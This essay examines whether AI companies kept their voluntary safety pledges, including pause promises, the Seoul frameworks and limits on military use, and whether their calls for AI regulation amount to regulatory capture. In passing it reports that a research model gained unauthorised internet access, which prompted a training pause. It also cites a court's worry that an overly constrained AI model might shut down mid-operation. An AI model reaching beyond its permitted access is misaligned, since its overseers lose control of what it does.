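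Stopping alone is a real problem, but it was already one in 2023, when Anthropic refused in its footnote to use other companies' models as an excuse. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to think the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exit, which would have rewarded it for arguing that each model added only a little risk. A threshold that triggers a pause also gives a company a reason not to admit crossing it. But Williams and Freund worry that other developers will now loosen their own rules, and they note that Anthropic will still largely judge its own progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider the change a broken commitment.

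I think they are right. The pledge lasted 29 months, and Anthropic dropped it before any model had required the company to give anything up to keep it. In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. METR found in November, while reviewing one of these reports, that AI had sped up the company's research. In April 2026 Anthropic also said more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but any company can do that.

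### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's cap on investors' profits did not last either. In 2023 *The Economist* reported that the cap, originally 100 times what the first investors put in, would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, reaching about 250 times after five years and 620 times after ten. The cap had constrained OpenAI little while the company was small, but it became a real obstacle to raising money, and OpenAI announced its end in May 2025. The nonprofit kept control, but only after two state attorneys general became involved.

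In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a new team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share. Both of the team's leaders had just left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

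OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's policy is its Preparedness Framework. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI rated models from low to critical on several dangers. It would release only models rated medium or below after safeguards, and continue developing only those rated high or below. In an April 2025 rewrite, it stopped tracking the danger that models could be used to persuade people on a large scale. It also added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any such change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's rewrite ten months later also made its limits depend on competitors, with fewer conditions on using the exception.

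OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are better evidence of restraint. On August 18 it announced that it would stop some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Axios reported that it planned to rewrite its safety rules. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Losing 11 days of work on its best models while competitors were releasing new ones every few weeks was a real but modest sacrifice. In November Anthropic decided on a longer delay, putting off its next main training run by at least six weeks.

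Both of OpenAI's pauses also responded to trouble that had already appeared, and the company chose when to stop and resume. They were more like a factory halting its line after an accident than a company keeping a promise it would rather break. Anthropic withdrew its model Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its public release, because the US Commerce Department had ordered it to.

### Scoring the 2023 and 2024 commitments

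In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models before release, protect them from theft, and report on their limits. Other companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

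The method measures what companies disclose, so a company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it gets no credit. Some low scores probably reflect secrecy rather than broken promises. But a promise gives outsiders little reason to trust a company if they can't tell whether the company kept it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would state when a risk became intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. More companies signed later, but Williams and Freund counted only 12 with frameworks of this kind by March 2026.

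*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another. Few companies put a number on the risk they would accept or specified what would make them stop. The criteria demand more than the companies promised in Seoul, so the scores don't measure how many of those commitments the companies kept.

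Some failures were clearer. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and said the final version would follow within three months, but it took six. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report on it weeks later, and 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking the promise of openness it made in Seoul. On its transparency page, updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists the Seoul commitments among those it is "meeting and working towards". That is hard to reconcile with its new policy, in which the company says it can't commit unilaterally to the safeguards it recommends, and so does not clearly promise to withhold a model that lacks them. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company decide which risks are intolerable.

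### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, regularly grades developers on safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, it collected evidence up to June 3 on nine companies across 37 indicators. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

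| Company | Grade (out of 4.3) | Promise to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Weakened or dropped |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Weakened or dropped |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Weakened or dropped |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Weakened or dropped |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | No published safety framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | No published safety framework |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Framework doesn't tie danger thresholds to release decisions |
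| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No published safety framework |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | No full safety framework |

The companies that had promised the least ranked last. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and said that the leaders of Mistral, a French developer, downplay the most serious risks. Mistral and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had both signed the Seoul commitments, but the institute was still asking them to publish a proper framework more than a year after the deadline.

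But the grades depend on research, openness and published policies as well as on keeping promises, and a company can get credit for a policy it has since weakened. Two of the indicators are whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organized and whether it answered the institute's survey. The four companies with the highest grades had all retreated from their promises to pause. The reviewers also found that the public assurances of the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how their companies behaved commercially or on legislation. They did not say this of Anthropic.

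### Limits on military use

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It let that contract lapse, so the promise cost it business. In February 2025 it removed the ban from its principles. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defense agencies and contractors in November 2024. Anthropic also loosened its rules from 2024, letting some government agencies use its models in ways it forbade to ordinary customers. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI and Mistral were already seeking defense partnerships.

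Every company that had banned military use gave up or relaxed the ban once the work became valuable. Some gave reasons other than money, such as the belief that democracies should have the best AI. Those reasons may be sincere, but the companies could have considered them when they made their promises.

Anthropic kept its limits on using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon then wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow these two uses. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated basic rights.

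In late February 2026, after months of talks had failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

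Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports that Lin found the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which didn't suggest a real fear of sabotage.

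On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models" shutting down mid-operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted the full court would probably take the case.

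A serious argument against Anthropic's position is that voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon, but not a software company that decides which lawful operations the army may carry out. That is a reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but hardly a reason to stop its contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all.

Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which would make this by far the most expensive limit that any AI developer has kept. That figure comes from a lawsuit in which large losses help Anthropic's case. Despite the dispute, investors valued the company at about $1.76 trillion on its first day of trading in November. Still, Anthropic kept the limits when dropping them would have ended the dispute.

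The effect of these limits is less certain. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between Claude and a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that its use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. Both statements can be true, but they show that Anthropic knows little about how its military customers use Claude.

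### The MisAnthropic Statement

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. Before trading started, its president, Daniela Amodei, called it "an unusual company" and said its safety-first culture set it apart from other technology companies. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters that day.

A day earlier, critics had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees. They also say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that serve its interests.

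The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement, according to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026). In its own announcement, the center says only that it "joined" the coalition, but the statement's contact addresses are the center's. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Researchers who want AI development to stop signed it, as did Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement to speed it up. A few signatories compete or have competed with Anthropic, including xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin.

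The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair, because the company announced the February change in a long post and explained its reasons. The charge about racing is also accurate, and Anthropic has never hidden that it is trying to build such systems. But its competitors are doing the same, and most of them have promised less. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement four months after the institute had ranked Anthropic first. The two judgments are compatible, since the best grade was a C+. The organizers say they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company. That is a reasonable standard for testing an appeal to character, but it also lets a company avoid such criticism by promising nothing.

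In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an article about Anthropic's break with former allies, a company spokesperson said that it had sought to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. In September, when a researcher resigned and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, the company said that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, which the index supports. Neither statement addressed its dropped promise to pause.

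### Whether a stronger mission meant more promises kept

The lasting restraint among nuclear operators and DNA researchers came with outside checks, penalties, specific limits and nearly full participation, and it required fairly little sacrifice. AI developers meet these conditions only in part. Outside evaluators have worked inside two of the companies since the autumn, by invitation. Most of the limits depend on the companies' own judgments about risk. Participation is incomplete, since DeepSeek and Alibaba have published no frameworks. A company that paused for long could also lose its place at the frontier.

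Since January 2026, a California law has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. Anthropic complies through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. California would therefore probably find it hard to fine Anthropic for breaking the promises in that policy, which are its best known.

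Companies with stronger mission claims made more promises and kept more of them. A hypothetical company that kept 12 of 20 promises would have a lower rate than one that kept 3 of 4, but the public would get more from it. Anthropic and OpenAI resemble the first company, while Mistral made few promises and kept fewer. But xAI, which says its mission is to understand the universe, got an F, so a mission claim alone predicts little.

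The companies behave more alike when a promise becomes hard to keep. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their promises to pause, whatever they had said about their missions. The main exception is Anthropic's two limits on military use, which it kept. These limits covered particular uses, and a powerful customer demanded that Anthropic drop them, so people would have noticed if it had given way. The decision to pause, by contrast, depended on ambiguous tests that Anthropic ran and interpreted itself.

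## Are AI developers' requests for special rules a form of capture?

Within about two weeks of Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing AI development, writers on the left and the right accused Anthropic and OpenAI of trying to capture their future regulator. Some thought the companies wanted to escape existing law, while others thought they wanted new laws that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

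### The charge

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout treats preemption of state law, immunity from antitrust law and a regulator for AI alone as parts of a single demand. She argues that each would move AI companies away from juries and state attorneys general and toward institutions that are "far easier to control". She thinks the companies' leaders learned to expect such treatment because Section 230 spared internet firms ordinary liability for thirty years.

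Teachout argues that existing law already deters disasters. Investors won't fund a product that could bring ruinous lawsuits, so companies don't build it. Lawsuits against car and drug makers exposed dangers that regulators had missed, and some led to new safety rules. Many states and private plaintiffs are also harder to capture than one federal agency. She would add new safety laws to the existing ones.

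Teachout's argument is weak where it treats AI companies as if they had all asked for the same things. OpenAI and Google sought preemption, while Amodei sought the antitrust waiver. Amodei's November proposal would keep liability and state law and add duties on top of them, which is close to what Teachout recommends. The two disagree mainly over the waiver and the new agency.

The conservative commentator Erick Erickson makes the second accusation in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He notes that Amodei's September essay asks for outside audits but does not mention product liability. An audit costs about the same for a company of any size, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. A $10 million audit would take 0.02 percent of a large company's $50 billion revenue but half of a start-up's $20 million revenue.

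Amodei's testing rule would cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, so most start-ups would pay nothing at first. But a fixed threshold would cover more companies over time. If training a model at the threshold costs $100 million and computing gets 30 percent cheaper every year, the same training would cost about $17 million five years later, and many more companies would need the audit.

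Erickson also objects to who would staff the new system. Investors in Anthropic, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, fund AI safety groups, and he expects a regulator to take its advisers from those groups. His concern is fair, because METR's rule against gifts from AI developers' employees doesn't obviously cover investors. These ties are evidence of an opportunity for capture, as is the movement of officials between the Pentagon and its suppliers.

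Critics on the right disagree about what Anthropic wants. Erickson says it prefers audits to liability, but an earlier opinion article in the Washington Examiner complained that it was trying to burden competitors by endorsing laws that add liability costs. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, had called Anthropic's approach "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". If both supporting liability and omitting it count as signs of capture, neither is much evidence of it.

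The columnist Timothy Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big business doesn't need to take over rules it created. This is closer to Stigler's theory, in which industries acquire regulation from the start, than to Bernstein's, in which they wear down a regulator that at first opposed them. In R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, Adam Thierer observes that established AI companies often write regulation. Lawmakers who know little about the technology ask the companies for help.

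Other critics want strong rules but distrust the companies' role in making them. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that developers' decisions need to serve the public interest. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic already has the audits he wants the government to require. Viscusi noticed that textile firms likewise stopped objecting to cotton dust limits once they had met them.

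### The case for special rules

Lawsuits deter a company only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm to the public is $20 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Liability also comes too late for the worst accidents, which might leave nobody to sue.

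Teachout expects investors to restrain AI companies instead. She wrote in September that investors won't buy shares in a company that discloses its product could destroy civilization. Two months later, investors bought Anthropic's shares although the company had disclosed risks of that kind. She could reply that liability law is too weak to frighten investors, which is why she wants to strengthen it. Stronger liability would help with moderate harms, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, but after a catastrophe a company still couldn't pay more than it has.

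People with no stake in an AI developer have also asked for a new regulator. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare American technology policy to badly patched software, because when Congress doesn't write laws for a new technology, the government stretches laws meant for other industries, and every patch makes the next one harder. AI developers depend on data brokers, cloud computing and app stores, and Congress never dealt with the problems in those markets either. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to reorganize the system and set up a new expert agency. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September for a cabinet-level agency to police AI. Since critics of the industry want such an agency too, a company's request for one is weak evidence that it is seeking capture.

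AI developers argue for joint limits by saying that any company that slows down alone will lose ground to the others. Anthropic gave this reason in February for dropping its promise to pause. The argument obviously served Anthropic's interests, but the problem is real, and federal law could solve it for American companies by binding all of them at once.

A company may also ask for burdensome duties because it sincerely wants them. The waiting period that Amodei wants in law is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. This weakens Karpf's objection, because the law would require Anthropic to do something it doesn't do now. But Anthropic would have to wait longer only if Congress passed the law, so asking for it carries little risk when passage is unlikely.

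The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes Axios journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, who wrote on December 2 that AI companies "don't trust themselves, or each other" to control what they are building. The site adds that perhaps the companies only want to block new competitors.

### The antitrust waiver and the September lawsuit

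Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Teachout agrees that companies don't need to collude to share safety information. They are mostly right about sharing information, since antitrust law doesn't generally stop a company from telling its rivals how to prevent a cyberattack, and an unsure company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan.

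An agreement to release models more slowly is different, because it limits what customers can buy. Amodei acknowledged the problem in September, writing that it would help if the government would "mediate or at least enable these discussions". Erickson takes this as the strongest evidence of a cartel, because it shows Amodei knew that the talks would otherwise raise an antitrust problem. But asking the government to supervise the talks suggests that Amodei was not trying to hide a conspiracy.

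A narrow waiver has precedents. During the pandemic in 2020, the government used the Defense Production Act to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate under official supervision, with protection from antitrust claims. The attorney general first had to find that no method less harmful to competition would reasonably work. Under similar conditions, AI companies could agree on a safety test, but not on prices. However, a safety waiver could also protect agreements that mainly benefit the companies. For example, a slower release schedule reduces danger, but it also lets each company earn money from its existing models for longer.

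Congress had not enacted a waiver by early December 2026. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit say the companies have already agreed to slow down. They rely heavily on public statements by the companies' leaders. Amodei called for a slower pace, Altman endorsed parts of the plan, and Karpf reports that Musk responded favorably.

The plaintiffs must show an agreement, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that parallel behavior alone isn't enough. Competitors may also lobby together. In 1961 the Court rejected truckers' antitrust case against a group of railroads that had secretly paid for a publicity campaign to obtain laws that hurt trucking. AI companies can therefore jointly ask Congress to slow them all down. They would face greater legal risk if they had privately agreed on the pace, and their public statements don't prove that they did.

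### What the companies did about actual laws

Requests for future rules show what companies say they want. Their lobbying on actual bills is better evidence, and they often took opposing sides.

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, to remove a planned state agency and to limit the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Wiener accepted much of this, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models rather than the most dangerous uses.

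In 2024 Anthropic argued against creating a regulator, so this record doesn't fit a long-standing plan to obtain a friendly one. Altman changed his mind in the other direction. In 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous and that a patchwork of state rules "would be quite bad" (quoted in The Patriot Post, 2025).

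After the veto, Newsom asked a panel of academics for advice, and Wiener wrote a lighter bill, SB 53. It requires developers to follow a published safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against it. OpenAI urged Newsom to count companies that had accepted certain federal or European commitments as complying with California's rules. Under SB 1047, a company whose model caused serious harm could have owed a tenth of the cost of the computing used to train it, or $50 million if the computing cost $500 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

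New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also became weaker. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Industry groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who persuaded legislators to replace much of the text with language like California's. The new text dropped the ban and cut the top fine to $3 million. Hochul strengthened the act in one respect by adding an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final version, which she signed in December.

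*Time* reported that OpenAI asked European officials in 2022 not to class its general-purpose AI systems as high-risk. The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't automatically class them that way. The French developer Mistral also lobbied against binding rules for general-purpose models, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. The Act still imposed binding duties, with stricter ones for the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to meet them, but Meta refused. In July 2025 Mistral and more than 40 other European companies asked for a two-year pause, and in November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses.

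Of AI developers' requests, federal preemption of state AI laws would remove law most directly. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court, but a president can't cancel a state law by order. Congress left preemption out of the 2025 defense bill and had not passed a preemption statute by early December 2026.

Companies also spent on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favors light national rules over state ones, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees for state races. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safety rules, and a committee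 linked to the group backed Bores.

Spending on ordinary lobbying was also uneven. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the federal government, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so its total is a better measure of its capacity to lobby than of its effort on any one bill.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what officials think the problem is, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and ten described influence over academics. The experts worried mostly about capture that produces no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that neglects some goals. The interviews record what informed people believe rather than what happened, but the later history of SB 53 and the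 RAISE Act is closer to the outcomes they feared than to a licensing scheme that shuts out start-ups.

### Who wrote the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits Carney's description better than any law does. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg discussed it with Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before Trump's lunch with technology leaders on September 29. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported this, citing three sources. Politico then confirmed it with five people, two of whom said Huang and administration officials had also helped with the text.

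Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the four layers of control that each company promised:

- controls on a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories already followed several of these practices. The accord sets no penalties and no deadline. Each company finds its own outside auditor. Under the same arrangement in Gujarat, most pollution audits were false. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

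The public can hardly have lost much from companies' promises to do what they were mostly doing already. The public would lose more if the accord took the place of a law. Basu describes the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's response to a run of safety failures, and reports that Sacks treated it as a finished success. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the administration had opposed strict rules long before Zuckerberg's dinner conversation, so it probably wouldn't have regulated even without the accord.

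The accord doesn't give the companies an antitrust waiver. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that informal approval by officials did not protect oil companies from prosecution for fixing prices. Trump's signature won't protect the AI companies from prosecution either if their regular meetings move from discussing safety methods to discussing release dates.

### Testing the charge

Carpenter and Moss ask for a model of the public interest that evidence could disprove. A reasonable one for AI is that developers should pay for the harm they cause, inspectors whom they neither choose nor pay should check for the gravest dangers before an AI model is used, and rules should keep out no more competitors than safety requires. The liability requirement would be wrong if it stopped useful products without making anyone safer, and the inspection requirement would be wrong if inspectors found nothing that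 companies had missed.

American policy is far from this, but Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires a shift away from the public interest. Only a few shifts are clear. Trump repealed an order in January 2025 that had made developers share safety test results with the government, Hochul weakened the RAISE Act, and the December 2025 order put pressure on states. California's SB 53 moved the other way, since the state had no comparable law before.

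The final requirement is that the industry caused the shift on purpose. Companies clearly tried to weaken the California and New York bills. But Newsom had objections of his own to SB 1047, and Hochul kept an oversight office that many in the industry didn't want. Without a record of private discussions like Olney's letter, nobody can say how much the lobbying mattered. The companies' fights with one another make its effect even harder to judge, because almost any result would have pleased some of them.

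| Request | Who supported it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat of SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Disclosure law in California (SB 53) | Anthropic; Meta lobbied against it | In force since January 2026 |
| Weaker RAISE Act | Industry groups | Signed in weakened form |
| Federal preemption | OpenAI, Google; Anthropic opposed a ban without federal rules | Executive order only |
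| Antitrust waiver | Anthropic | Not law |
| Mandatory testing and a speed limit | Anthropic | Not law |
| Voluntary controls | Meta drafted the accord and five other companies signed | Signed, with no penalties |

The evidence of capture is strongest where companies asked for fewer legal restrictions. There is good evidence of intent and action, and some evidence of corrosive capture in New York, although the proof of causation is incomplete. Carney is right about the accord, which a regulated company drafted for the government to endorse. Teachout is right, as are Hanley and Rao, that a broad antitrust waiver would free the companies from a law that protects the public, but Congress hasn't granted one.

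The charge of capture is weakest against the request that prompted it, which was for federal licensing of AI models. No federal agency licenses them, so none has yet kept a start-up out of the market. Amodei's proposal could eventually keep start-ups out, depending on who sets the thresholds and chooses the testers. The company that has done most to promote federal licensing has also had the least success with this administration, whose advisers accuse it of capture.
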